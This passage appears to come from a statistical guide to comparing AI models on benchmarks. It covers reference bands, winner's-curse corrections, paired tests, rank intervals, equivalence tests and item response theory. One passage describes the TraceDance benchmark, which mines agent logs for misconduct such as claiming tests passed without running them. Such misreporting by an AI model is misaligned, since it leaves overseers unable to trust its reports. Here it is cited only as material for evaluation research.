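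If the claim is about particular models, the tester doesn't need any of these intervals. For a company that already uses E and is thinking of switching to the candidate, the scores of A to D are irrelevant, and a paired comparison with E is simpler and more precise. A claim that the candidate beats all five models takes five such comparisons. If replacing C with another model of the same sort would leave the claim unchanged, the claim is about a group. Otherwise it is about named models, and a band only throws away information about which model scored what.

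### How often a comparable model lands inside

The reliability of the lowest-to-highest band doesn't depend on a bell curve, and deriving it takes only counting. Rank the candidate together with the n reference models. If nothing sets the candidate apart in advance, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. It comes top with probability 1/(n + 1) and bottom with the same probability. Otherwise it is inside the band, so, ignoring ties,

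probability of landing inside = (n − 1)/(n + 1).

With five references, a new model from the same group has a 4/6, or 67%, chance of scoring within their range. The chance rises to 82% with ten references, 90% with twenty and 95% with 39. An ordinary member of the group would beat all five references one time in six, so the candidate's first place in the example is weak evidence that it is special. Better measurement wouldn't change this, because one of the six models would still be the best even if the tester knew all six true scores exactly.

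The 67% is also an average over all the bands a tester might have drawn. Some sets of five models happen to have scores close together, and about a fifth of five-model bands cover less than half of the group. The tester can't tell from the scores alone whether theirs is one of these. A tester would need 93 models to be 95% confident that the lowest and highest scores enclose at least 95% of the group.

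The formula requires the models to be exchangeable, which means that before seeing any scores, the tester has no reason to expect one to do better than another, so shuffling their names would make no difference. The models don't have to be independent, but the tester has to treat them alike. Giving the candidate three runs and keeping the best one, for example, would break the condition.

Progress also breaks the assumption of exchangeability, since developers usually release a new model because it is better than the last one. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) analysed a snapshot of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with 173 entries and found that the top score rose 13 times in 2025 alone. If the entries had been exchangeable, the second would have had a 1/2 chance of setting a record, the third a 1/3 chance, and so on. Adding these chances, and counting the first entry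 as a record, gives an expected total of fewer than six records over the leaderboard's whole history.

If A to E date from last year and the candidate is new, the one-in-six figure doesn't apply. The candidate would probably finish above the band simply because models have improved since then. A tester who wants to know whether the candidate is unusual for its time needs references from the same few months. That usually means having fewer of them, and going from five to three lowers the chance of landing inside the band to 50%.

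### How much of the band is noise

Some of the distance between 62% and 73% is sampling noise. If five equally skilled models each had a true score of 68%, a single run of each on 200 questions would give scores with a standard error of about 3.3 points. If the errors were independent, the highest and lowest of the five scores would differ by 2.33 standard errors on average, or 7.7 points. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average difference would be 5.4 points, about half the width of the band in the example.

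With ten equal models and the same correlation, the spread would be about 7.2 points. The lowest-to-highest band can widen but never narrow as the tester adds references, so bands are hard to compare unless they contain the same number of models. Running each model more times reduces the false spread. If a third of each score's variance comes from chance in the answers, ten runs of each of the five models reduce it from 5.4 points to 3.4.

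The tester can estimate how much the models really differ by subtracting variances:

true variance = observed variance − noise variance × (1 − correlation).

The observed variance of the five scores is 18.5, and their average noise variance is 10.8. At a correlation of 0.5, half of the noise variance is common to all the models and doesn't spread them apart. Subtracting the other half leaves 18.5 − 5.4 = 13.1, for a true standard deviation of 3.6 points instead of the observed 4.3. This is only a rough guide, because with five models the 95% confidence interval for the observed standard deviation alone runs from 2.6 to 12.4 points. The tester has a fairly good estimate of the noise but a very poor one of the total variance. In some sets of references, the noise will exceed the observed variance and the subtraction will give a negative number. Testers usually then report zero, meaning that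 the scores show no clear differences between the models.

Whether to subtract the noise depends on what the tester compares with the band. The candidate's 75% comes from a single run on 200 questions and is as noisy as the reference scores, so the fair comparison is with a band that still includes the noise. The corrected figure better describes how much models of this kind differ in skill. The correction also matters if the candidate has had many more runs than the references, because the uncorrected band is then too wide.

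The edges of the lowest-to-highest band depend entirely on models A and E, so removing C changes nothing. Removing A moves the lower edge from 62% to 66%. Removing E moves the upper edge from 73% to 71%, which doubles the candidate's lead over the band from four questions to eight. Rerunning E would have a similar effect. If a third of E's variance comes from its answers, a second run on the same 200 questions would typically differ from the first by about 2.6 points, more than the candidate's original two-point lead. The prediction interval's upper limit is steadier, at 81.1% with all five models, 80.6% without A and 80.2% without E.

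A band based on the top few models is sensitive to the addition of a new model. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) measured how closely 14 open models agreed with a consensus when they applied written criteria, and used the top three to set a reference level. Adding one much more capable model lowered that level from 0.77 to 0.72 for creative writing and from 0.62 to 0.55 for mathematics, because the new model entered the top three but agreed with the consensus less than the original three did. This reclassified 13 of the 65 criteria that the study had called bounded. The paper attributes the changes to the moved reference as much as to the data and reports them "for completeness only".

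### Why the highest score is too high

E's 73% probably overstates its skill. E sets the edge of the band because it came first, and a model is more likely to come first when it has been lucky. If the tester had picked E in advance, its score on 200 questions would be as likely to be too low as too high. If five models were equally skilled, the best score would be 2.7 points too high on average.

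The variances in the example give a rough correction for the scores. Noise that the models don't share accounts for 5.4 of the 18.5 variance in scores, or 29%. E is 5 points above the mean, so about 1.5 of those points are probably luck, and its skill is nearer 71.5%. The same reasoning raises A from 62% to just under 64%. The candidate's 75% needs no such correction if the tester chose the candidate before seeing its score. If the tester chose it only because it topped a table, its score is inflated for the same reason as E's.

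A claim that a candidate beats the references is conservative when the band's upper edge is inflated, because the candidate has to do slightly better than it should to get above that edge. The same bias favors the opposite claim, that some existing model is already about as good. OpenAI made this kind of claim in its case for releasing gpt-oss-120b, which rested on at least one open model coming close on most of the evaluations. Picking the closest rival separately on each evaluation makes the gap more likely to look small by chance.

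Xu and colleagues estimate how much the winner's score is inflated by resampling the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, they draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, with repeats allowed, and rank all the models on those tasks alone. They then measure how far the top model's score on the draw exceeds that model's score on the full 500. To get the correction, they average this excess over 5,000 draws and scale it down, because smaller sets of tasks are noisier. The draws have to be smaller than the full set because some models may be equally good, and in full-size draws, chance gaps between those models on the original leaderboard would look like real differences.

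This lowers the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. Seven of the 13 record-setting improvements in 2025 were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest was on a set of only 50 tasks, and Xu and colleagues calculate that halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks. The correction also depends on how many models are close to the top. Two parts of Tau2-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, have 114 tasks and seven models each. The correction was 0.2 points in the part where a single model led clearly, with 98%, and 2.2 points in the part where five models were too close to separate.

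To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored the winner on the other half. The winner's first score was 2.38 points too high on average, and the correction reduced the error to 0.73. They acknowledge that the method can overcorrect when the true gaps are about as large as the noise. They worked from one published set of answers and say the effect of generating new answers needs separate assessment.

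Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) faced a more severe version of the problem in *The Capability Frontier*. They wanted to know how well 21 models could do together if each question went to the model most likely to answer it correctly. They ran every model ten times on each question of 16 benchmarks. The obvious method was to average the highest success rates on each question, but this can overestimate how well the models would do. If all 21 models have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the luckiest will be right in about eight of its ten runs, and this method will record 79% instead of 50%.

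Their main correction uses the fact that the bias shrinks as the number of runs grows. They calculate the inflated figure for different numbers of runs, fit a curve and read off the level toward which it falls. The simplest such curve is

inflated figure = true figure + b/G^λ,

where G is the number of runs, and b and λ describe the size of the bias and how fast it fades. In their simulations λ was between 0.25 and 0.75, but the curve fitted well only from about 50 runs. With ten they had to use a more flexible formula, and they admit that extrapolating from so few carries uncertainty.

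As a check, the researchers built a statistical model in which each question has a difficulty and a topic, and each AI model has an aptitude for each topic. It uses all the data together to estimate each AI model's chance of success on each question, so a lucky streak on a single question counts for less. The highest estimated chance then replaces the highest observed success rate. This method depends on how they set up the statistical model. They tested both methods on synthetic data with known answers.

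The corrections were small on most benchmarks. The average over all 16 fell only from 89.4% to 88.8%, because the models got many questions right every time, and luck did not affect the results on those questions. The largest drop was on BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 53.6% to 49.1%.

A tester could extrapolate the upper edge of an ordinary band in the same way, by running all the references several times and tracking how the top average score falls as runs are added. This would remove the luck in the answers, but some luck would remain from the choice of questions. A simpler precaution is to choose the top reference on one set of questions and score it on another. Splitting the 200 questions in half gives a fair score for the chosen model, but using only 100 questions raises the standard error to about 4.5 points.

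### Choosing the reference models

No formula can correct for a badly chosen reference set. Medical laboratories have more experience choosing reference sets than AI testers do, because a blood test result also means little until it is compared with other people's results. The standard guideline for making that comparison is *Defining, Establishing, and Verifying Reference Intervals in the Clinical Laboratory* (2010), which the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) prepared with the international federation of clinical chemists.

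CLSI prefers laboratories to write down who qualifies as a reference person before taking any samples. For well-studied tests, this means listing the conditions that exclude someone, such as a recent illness, and the traits that require separate intervals, such as age or sex. A tester can do the same with models by deciding which release dates, sizes and types of access qualify before looking at scores. Otherwise the tester can easily find a reason to leave out an inconvenient model, and leaving out E alone doubles the candidate's lead.

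Related models add less information to a band than the same number of unrelated ones. If C, D and E were three versions of one model with nearly the same skill, the tester would in effect have three references instead of five, and the chance that an unrelated newcomer lands inside the band would drop from 67% to about 50%. An extreme case is the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in Xu and colleagues' snapshot, where three of the first seven entries run Claude 4.5 Opus with different agent software. A band drawn from those seven would run from 76.8% to 79.2%, with Claude 4.5 Opus at both edges.

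The three entries in that example use different software, and at least two differ in how much reasoning the model was set to do, so the 2.4 points between them reflect setup and chance rather than a difference between models. CLSI requires laboratories to define every condition that could affect a result, from fasting to the type of instrument, and to apply the same conditions to reference people and patients. For AI models, the equivalent list would include the prompt, tools, token budget and computing resources. In Anthropic's experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, changing only the resource limits moved one model's score by 6 points, which suggests that a careless setup could shift a reference by half the width of the band in the example.

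Copying reference scores from developers' announcements saves money but gives up control over these conditions. Developers have good reason to find the settings that suit their own model, so if the tester runs the candidate with a plain setup, it will look weaker than it is. Copied totals also rule out paired comparisons. Medical laboratories can take a similar shortcut by calculating a reference interval from results already in a hospital's database. CLSI regards such intervals as rough estimates at best, because nobody has checked that the people in the database were healthy.

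References also go out of date. If the developers of D and E released updates that each scored 3 points higher, the upper edge would move from 73% to 76%, and the candidate would move from above the band to inside it with no change in its own score. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so a reference score should be reported with the exact version and the date of the run.

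### How many references medicine requires

CLSI defines a reference interval as the range that contains a stated share, usually 95%, of results in the reference population. Its preferred method ranks the results and makes no assumption about the shape of their distribution. The method requires at least 39 people, the same number as in the formula for the lowest-to-highest band and for the same reason. With 39 results, the lowest and highest are the estimates of the interval's two limits.

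But CLSI advises against relying on the two most extreme results, which may be errors or flukes. It recommends at least 120 people for each interval, including each subgroup that gets its own. This is enough to calculate a confidence interval for each limit without assuming the results follow a bell curve. *An innovative approach based on real-world big data mining* argues that even 120 is far too few for measurements that vary widely between people.

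Another rule is that the 90% confidence interval for each limit should be less than a fifth as wide as the reference interval. Davis and Hamilton give an approximate formula for this confidence interval when the data follow a bell curve: the limit plus or minus 2.81 × s/√n. For the five reference models, whose band runs from 60% to 76%, the formula puts the upper limit between 71% and 82%. That confidence interval is nearly two-thirds as wide as the band, more than three times what the rule allows. Meeting the rule would take more than 50 models, even if the data followed a bell curve perfectly.

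A few bad results can also distort a band built from a small sample. Davis and Hamilton note that if three people in a sample of 100 have an undiagnosed disease, one of them can set the lower limit. With five models, one misconfigured run can do the same. A rule for removing outliers doesn't solve this in such a small set, because it would often delete valid scores. CLSI supports deleting an extreme result if its distance from the next one is at least a third of the whole range. Model A is 4 points below model B and the range is 11 points, so the rule would delete A and narrow the band to 66% to 73%. The rule deletes a valid result less than 1% of the time with 120 results from a bell curve, but would do so 56% of the time with five scores drawn at random from an even spread.

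A laboratory needs fewer people if it adopts a reference interval that someone else has established. CLSI's verification guide allows this if the original interval was based on at least 120 people and the populations and methods are comparable. The laboratory can then check the interval by testing 20 of its own reference people, and the interval fails if more than two fall outside it. AI testing doesn't yet have a reference set comparable to the original 120 people, and even 20 models would be a large set for most evaluations.

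Testers can't simply copy these numbers. People's blood chemistry changes little from one decade to the next, so a laboratory can recruit slowly and use the interval for years. A tester who waited for 120 comparable models would end up with several generations of them, which are not exchangeable. Many AI models also share training data or descend from one another, whereas healthy volunteers are mostly unrelated. The comparison group may also be tiny. OpenAI named three leading open models when it compared them with gpt-oss-120b.

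Testers can re-examine a model as often as the budget allows, an advantage they don't have with patients. CLSI leaves measurement noise in its intervals because a patient's result will contain the same noise. With models, a tester can use more questions and more runs to reduce the noise in both the reference scores and the new model's score. But with only five reference models, the 95% prediction interval for a sixth would remain more than 20 points wide if the true standard deviation across models is 3.6.

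## Testing whether a model is above, within or level with the band

The simplest band in the example runs from A's 62% to E's 73%, and the candidate's 75% is outside it. To find out whether the candidate is better than the five reference models or was only luckier, the tester goes through five steps:

1. Decide what to claim, and how large a difference matters, before seeing the scores.
2. Compare the candidate with each reference model on the same questions.
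3. Correct for the number of comparisons.
4. Work out which ranks the candidate could still hold.
5. Write up the result without claiming more than that.

### Deciding what to claim

"Above the band" means that the candidate's true score is higher than every reference model's. "Within the band" means that it is higher than the lowest and lower than the highest. Showing this takes two comparisons, so a tester who fails to show that the candidate is above the band can't conclude that it is within it. "Level with" a model means that the two models' true scores differ by less than a stated margin. If the tester can show none of these, the result is unresolved, which happens often with 200 questions.

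The margin is the smallest difference that would matter to whoever uses the result. Without one, a very large benchmark can make a trivial lead statistically significant. The tester has to set the margin in advance, because a tester who can widen it afterwards can make almost any two scores look level.

### The candidate against E

E has the highest reference score, so it is normally the hardest model to beat. The candidate leads it by 2 points, with a paired standard error of about 3.1. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 points behind to 8 points ahead, so the test doesn't show which model is better.

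The same result follows from the 38 questions that only one of the two models got right, which split 21 to 17 in the candidate's favor. Tossing a fair coin 38 times would give a split at least that uneven 63% of the time.

Even if the candidate really were 2 points better on these questions, it could easily score lower on a repeat. If chance variation in the answers gives each score a standard error of 1.9 points, as in the earlier 70% example, the gap has a standard error of about 2.7 points from this source alone. Rerunning both models on the same questions would then reverse their order about 23% of the time, and running them on 200 new questions would reverse it about 26% of the time.

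The tester would need an observed lead of about 5 points, or ten questions, to show that the candidate is better than E at all, with a 5% risk of a false claim. Showing that it is better by more than 2 points would take an observed lead of about 7 points.

### Why overlapping error bars are a poor test

Two models' error bars can overlap even when a paired comparison shows a clear difference between them. The candidate's 95% interval runs from 69% to 81% and overlaps model B's, which runs from 59% to 73%. But if the candidate's marks are as strongly correlated with B's as with E's, its 9-point lead over B is 2.8 times the standard error of the difference, and a lead that large would rarely arise by chance. Many readers skip the paired comparison and check only for overlap, which gives the wrong answer for B, though it happens to give the right one for E, whose interval runs from 67% to 79%.

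Checking whether two intervals overlap is too strict a test because it adds the two margins of error in full, and independent errors are seldom both that large in opposite directions. For two independent scores with the same standard error, the 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap reaches 3.9 standard errors, but a gap of 2.8 standard errors is significant at the 5% level. If the models answered the same questions and their marks have a correlation of 0.5, a gap of 2.0 standard errors is enough.

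The strength of the evidence that two models differ is usually given as a p-value, the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the models were equal. Arawjo (2026) points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that when two models' 95% confidence intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.006, far below the usual threshold of 0.05.

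He is more worried about bars that show one standard error on each side, which AI developers plot more often. Such a bar has only about a 68% chance of containing the true score, but readers tend to assume it almost certainly does. Two of these bars can fail to overlap even when the p-value is as high as 0.16. A reader who relies on overlap will therefore miss real differences on some charts and see false ones on others, depending on what the bars represent.

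### Correcting for several comparisons

Each comparison can show a difference where none exists. A table of 15 models contains 105 pairs, and if all 15 were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about five false differences on average.

A tester who compares a candidate with five reference models doesn't need to correct for multiple tests to claim that the candidate is better than all five, because the candidate has to pass every test. If the claim is false, the candidate is no better than at least one reference model, and the test against that model gives a false pass at most 5% of the time. The tester does need a correction to report which of the five the candidate beats, because any of the five tests could then add a false success to the report.

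Holm's correction, from 1979, deals with this by setting the strictest threshold for the smallest p-value. With five comparisons, the tester divides the allowed risk by five for the smallest p-value, by four for the next, and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. The method works however the comparisons are correlated. In the example, the allowed risk is 2.5%, half of the usual 5%, because the other half goes to testing whether any reference model beats the candidate. The table assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the marks of any two models.

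| Reference model | Candidate's lead | Standard error | p-value (one-sided) | Holm threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 points | 3.3 | below 0.001 | 0.0050 | Candidate better |
| B | 9 points | 3.2 | 0.003 | 0.0063 | Candidate better |
| C | 7 points | 3.2 | 0.014 | 0.0083 | Unresolved |
| D | 4 points | 3.1 | 0.10 | not reached | Unresolved |
| E | 2 points | 3.1 | 0.26 | not reached | Unresolved |

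After the correction, the candidate is ahead of A and B, and the other three comparisons are inconclusive. Without the correction, it would also have been ahead of C.

### Rank intervals

A rank interval is the set of ranks that the data leave open for a model. The tester can build one by counting the results of the pairwise tests:

best possible rank = 1 + number of models shown to be better,

worst possible rank = number of models − number of models shown to be worse.

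No model is shown to be better than the candidate and two are shown to be worse, so the candidate's rank interval among the six models is first to fourth. By the same calculation, the intervals are first to fifth for D and E, first to sixth for C, second to sixth for B, and fourth to sixth for A.

The 95% guarantee for each of these intervals applies to one model chosen in advance. Someone who picks the winner after looking at the whole table needs intervals that are all correct at once with 95% probability. Holm's correction then has to cover 30 tests, one in each direction for every pair of models, and the candidate's interval widens to ranks 1 through 5.

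Another way to build rank intervals is to resample the questions thousands of times, rank the models on each draw, and take the middle 95% of each model's ranks as its interval. This is easy to do, but it is unreliable when models are equally good. One of two equal models will usually lead in the original results by luck, and because every draw comes from those results, the lead keeps reappearing as if it were real.

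Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, tested rank intervals in simulations where they knew the true ranks. When some models were tied, resampling intervals designed to contain the true ranks at least 90% of the time did so only 66% of the time. Intervals from pairwise tests did so 98% of the time. Pairwise intervals are somewhat wider than necessary, but that is the safer error for a table of closely matched models.

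### School and hospital league tables

Statisticians met this problem decades ago in league tables that ranked schools by exam results and hospitals by death rates. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter's *League Tables and Their Limitations* (1996) set out the statistical issues in both fields, and its resampling method for rank intervals became widely used. In *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, Marshall and Spiegelhalter called the ranks of institutions "extremely unreliable statistical summaries of performance" and warned that small institutions could get undeserved blame or credit. The same can happen to a model tested on few questions.

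*Annual league tables of mortality in neonatal intensive care units* (Parry, 1998) reported wide, overlapping intervals for nine British units that had treated 2,671 babies over about six years. *School League Tables* (Goldstein and Leckie, 2008) argued that schools' tables lack the information parents need and should no longer be published.

Later work replaced resampling with pairwise tests. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet, 2018) used a test that John Tukey developed in 1953. It sets one threshold for all pairs, based on how far apart the highest and lowest measured scores would be by chance if the true scores were all equal. In the paper's simulations of closely matched institutions, an earlier method based on simulated ranks was meant to get every interval right 90% of the time, but did so only 47%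 of the time with ten institutions and never with 50.

They applied Tukey's test to 61 Dutch hospitals that operated on weakened arteries in the abdomen. When the hospitals were ranked by deaths within 30 days, almost any of them could have held almost any position, but only seven could have been first when they were ranked by the type of surgery they used. The method can therefore find differences in a group of this size when they are large enough, although it could not rank these hospitals by death rate.

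### What counts as an observation

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) show in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* that the same answers can give a firm or a doubtful ranking, depending on what the tester treats as a sample. They used existing results for 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. Each model had answered every question under 100 differently worded prompts. They drew 100 questions from each subject to make the subjects comparable, which left 570,000 answers per model.

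Treating every answer as a separate observation gave each model a rank interval containing a single rank. Averaging each model's answers within each subject, and treating the 57 averages as a sample of possible subjects, made the intervals overlap, and three different models could have been fourth. The average gap between any two models was the same in both analyses. Only the estimate of its noise changed, because a model's lead in one subject often shrank or reversed in another.

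Treating the 100 prompts as the sample gave a ranking almost as precise as the first one, and cutting the prompts to 57 made little difference. For these models, the choice of subjects affects the ranking more than prompt wording does. Half a million answers provide only 57 observations for a claim about academic knowledge in general. This is an extreme case of the grouped questions that require clustered standard errors.

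In clinical knowledge, the models fell into several groups, but in virology nearly all of them were indistinguishable. In 27 of the 57 subjects, at least 14 of the 15 models could have been in the top three. When Neuhof and Benjamini required a lead of more than 2 points before calling one model better, the rank intervals overlapped in every version of the analysis, including the one with half a million observations.

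A buyer may care less about a model's average rank than about its likely rank on a new kind of task. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* provides a prediction interval for that rank. The method starts with the model's rank interval on each task, sorts the lower ends and the upper ends separately, and takes one value from each list, some way in from the extreme. With 47 MMLU subjects and the paper's settings, the prediction interval runs from the 12th lower end to the 36th upper end. If the new subject comes from the same population as the old ones, this interval contains the model's true rank on it at least 45% of the time.

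That is a weak guarantee, although the intervals did better in simulations. Neuhof and Benjamini checked it on ten held-out subjects, and all 15 models met it. Only Llama-3-70B-Instruct kept a fairly stable rank, while the other models' ranks varied from subject to subject. More questions per subject would not remove that variation.

They also calculated rank intervals for 45 models from the votes on Arena, a site where people choose the better of two answers. Only the leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a single possible rank. Kimi K2, in 11th place, could have been anywhere from ninth to twentieth. Arena's published ranges were the same for about half of the models and mostly narrower for the rest.

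### Groups without an order

*TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a table of results that support sorting models into groups but not ranking them all. The system searches the logs of working AI agents for moments when an agent did something undesirable, such as claiming that tests had passed without running them. It then puts another model in the same situation and grades what that model does next. The researchers built 107 small benchmarks this way and ran nine models on them. They calculated uncertainty intervals by resampling the 107 benchmarks 5,000 times.

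| Model | Pass rate | 95% confidence interval | 95% rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.5% | 28.7% to 38.2% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.3% | 24.8% to 34.0% | 2 to 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28.6% | 24.2% to 33.2% | 2 to 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.5% | 24.3% to 32.8% | 2 to 5 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 27.2% | 23.4% to 31.1% | 2 to 5 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 23.5% | 19.5% to 27.7% | 6 to 9 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 23.3% | 19.3% to 27.7% | 6 to 9 |
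| Kimi-K3 | 23.3% | 19.2% to 27.8% | 6 to 9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 22.9% | 19.1% to 26.9% | 6 to 9 |

The top two models' confidence intervals overlap by more than 5 points, but the lead is still clear. Both models were tested on the same benchmarks, so the lead can be judged by the interval for the gap between them. The gap is 4.2 points, and its interval runs from 1.7 to 6.6. Claude Opus 4.8 came first in 99.9% of the resamples.

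Two groups of four models come below the leader. Within each group, no model differs significantly from its neighbour, so ranking MiniMax-M3 seventh and Kimi-K3 eighth would be reporting noise.

The boundary between the two groups is less certain than the leader's position. GPT-5.6-Sol is 3.7 points ahead of Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, with an interval from 0.9 to 6.4, which implies a p-value of about 0.008. That is significant for a single comparison chosen in advance, but probably not after a Holm correction for all 36 pairs. The gap at the top has a p-value of about 0.001 or less and would remain significant after the correction. The rank intervals come from resampling, which tends to make them too narrow when models are this close.

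### No significant difference is not equality

The candidate and E don't differ significantly, but this doesn't show that they are equal, since the candidate could still be 8 points better. On a small enough test, almost no two models will differ significantly. With 20 questions and one run each, the tester could reliably detect only gaps of about 27 points or more.

This matters most when someone wants to find no difference. A developer who claims that a new model is no stronger than existing ones can get a non-significant result by testing it on very few questions. An equivalence test prevents this by requiring the developer to show that the models are similar. The tester fixes a margin, say 3 points, and then tries to rule out both that the candidate is at least 3 points better and that it is at least 3 points worse. If the data rule out both, each with a 5% risk of error, the two models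 are level within that margin. To support a claim that the candidate is no stronger, the tester only needs to rule out that it is at least 3 points better.

Suppose the candidate and E had each answered 150 of the 200 questions correctly. The gap would be zero, with a standard error of about 3.1 points. The one-sided 95% bound is 1.645 standard errors from the observed gap, so either model could still be about 5 points better than the other, and the two would fail an equivalence test with a 3-point margin despite their identical scores.

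Ten runs of each model would lower the bound to about 3.2 points if a third of each model's variance comes from its answers, but that is still too high to show that the models are within 2 points of each other. To have an 80% chance of showing this for two truly equal models, the tester would need about 4,000 questions with one run each. Showing equality takes a lot of testing, which is a problem for any rule that accepts similarity to a reference model as a reason for approval, as the EU Code of Practice can.

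The actual 2-point lead makes it even harder to claim similarity. The upper bound on the candidate's advantage over E is about 7 points, so the tester could say only that the candidate is unlikely to be stronger by more than that.

Al Mohamad and colleagues had the same difficulty with the Dutch death rates. Either the hospitals were equally good or there was too little data to tell them apart. A separate test for any variation between hospitals gave a p-value of 0.95, and they concluded that the hospitals differed little. They may be right, but too little data can also produce a high p-value. An upper limit on how much the hospitals could differ would have been better evidence.

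Min and colleagues report a similar result well. Most of their logs came from agents running Doubao models, so they checked whether this put the newer Doubao model at a disadvantage. They found no clear sign that it did, and wrote that the intervals exclude a disadvantage of more than about 3 points but not a smaller one.

### Wording the result

The example's result could appear in a report in several ways. An overstated version would be:

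"The candidate outperforms all five reference models."

This is true of the scores from one run but reads as a claim about the models, and the comparisons with C, D and E don't support it. An empty version would be:

"The candidate performs broadly in line with leading models."

Nobody could prove this wrong, because it gives no margin and names no model. A tester could have written the same sentence if the candidate had scored 70% or 78%. A correct version is longer:

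The candidate scored 75% and E, the best of five reference models, scored 73% in one run each on the same 200 questions. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is −4 to +8 points, so the test does not show whether the candidate is better than E. After we correct for five comparisons, the candidate is ahead of A and B, and it could rank anywhere from first to fourth among the six models.

This wording applies only to the six named models. Claiming that the candidate stands out from models of its kind would need more evidence, because an ordinary member of the group beats all five references one time in six.

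For a reader to check such a statement, the report has to give the number of questions and runs, the exact model versions and test settings, and how the tester chose the reference models. It should also specify the margin, when the tester fixed it, and whether the noise estimate treats questions, subjects or something else as the sample, because on MMLU that last choice determined whether there was a ranking at all. The report should include the question-by-question results or, if the developer can't release them, at least the standard error of each gap.

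Error bars need to be labelled with what they represent. Arawjo found bars from Scale AI, a company that runs leaderboards, labelled only as a "range". He also cites a finding that only 16% of 445 papers on AI benchmarks ran any statistical test. He recommends showing 95% intervals by default and fading the bar out toward the 99% and 99.9% limits, so that readers don't treat its end as a sharp cutoff.

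Finally, the report should list every comparison the tester made, including those with models or benchmarks left out of the table. If a tester tried the candidate on ten benchmarks and published only the one where it came first, a correction based on the five published comparisons would be too small.

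## Placing models on one scale fitted to many benchmarks

A reference band compares models that answered the same questions, but few benchmarks stay useful for long. Once the leading models score close to 100%, a benchmark can no longer separate them, and older models often get nothing right on the harder one that replaces it. There may be no benchmark that suits both a model from 2023 and one from 2026. A fitted scale solves this by linking benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them. It gives each model a single number, but that number also depends on other models' scores, so errors in those scores affect it.

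### Item Response Theory

Item Response Theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that originally served to analyse exams. Testers now apply it to AI models, as the US government did in its evaluation of DeepSeek. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, both on the same scale. In the simplest version, only the gap between the two matters:

chance of a right answer = 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

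A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73% when the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units above and 95% at three. It falls to 27%, 12% and 5% at one, two and three units below.

A second version adds a slope for each question, because some questions separate strong models from weak ones better than others do:

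chance of a right answer = 1/(1 + e^−(slope × (ability − difficulty))).

A model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance of answering correctly if the slope is 1, 88% if it is 2, and 62% if it is 0.5. If the slope is zero, every model has the same chance, so the question is useless for comparing them. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) fitted this version to the 14,042 questions of MMLU, using results from more than 6,500 models. The fitted slope was zero for 3,697 of the questions, over a quarter.

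Two models with the same score can also get different ability estimates, because the fit gives more weight to correct answers on questions with steeper slopes.

Nobody knows the abilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so a computer starts with rough guesses and adjusts them until the predicted chances match the actual answers as closely as possible. Takayama and Shimizu's program adjusts the abilities while holding the questions' difficulties and slopes fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

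The invented example shows how the linking works. Suppose that all questions on a benchmark are equally hard and have a slope of 1. Reference model E's score of 73% puts it 1.0 unit above the benchmark's difficulty, and the candidate's 75% puts it 1.1 units above. E also scores 27% on a second benchmark of 200 questions, which puts it 1.0 unit below that benchmark's difficulty, so the second benchmark is about 2 units harder than the first. Another model, F, takes only the second benchmark and scores 50%, which means its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty. F is therefore 2.0 units above the difficulty of the first benchmark, well above the candidate's 1.1, although F and the candidate have no questions in common.

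F's place depends on both of E's scores as well as F's own. F's answers alone would give a standard error of 0.14 units, but each of E's scores has a standard error of 0.16, and the three errors combine to 0.27. If E was lucky on the first benchmark, F will be placed too high, and so will every other model that took only the second. Linking the two benchmarks through five models like E would lower F's standard error to 0.17.

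### Scores near 0% and 100%

The logistic curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. On the flat parts, a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in ability. Under the same assumptions,

standard error of ability = 1/(slope × √(n × p × (1 − p))),

where n is the number of questions and p the score. With 200 questions and a slope of 1, this gives:

| Score | Standard error of the score | Ability above the benchmark's difficulty | Standard error of ability |
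|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 points | 0.0 | 0.14 |
| 75% | 3.1 points | 1.1 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 2.1 points | 2.2 | 0.24 |
| 95% | 1.5 points | 2.9 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 0.7 points | 4.6 | 0.71 |

As the score rises from 50% to 99%, its standard error falls to a fifth of its value, while the standard error of the estimated ability rises fivefold. Readers could easily mistake the small error bar on a score of 99% for a precise measurement of ability. At 99%, one more mistake would lower the score to 98.5% and the estimated ability by 0.41 units, twenty times the drop in ability from one more mistake at 50%. A score of 100% sets no upper limit on ability.

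Systematic errors grow in the same way. If 2% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a model that would score 50% with a correct key scores 49% and drops 0.04 units on the scale, while a model that would score 99% scores 97% and drops 1.1 units.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

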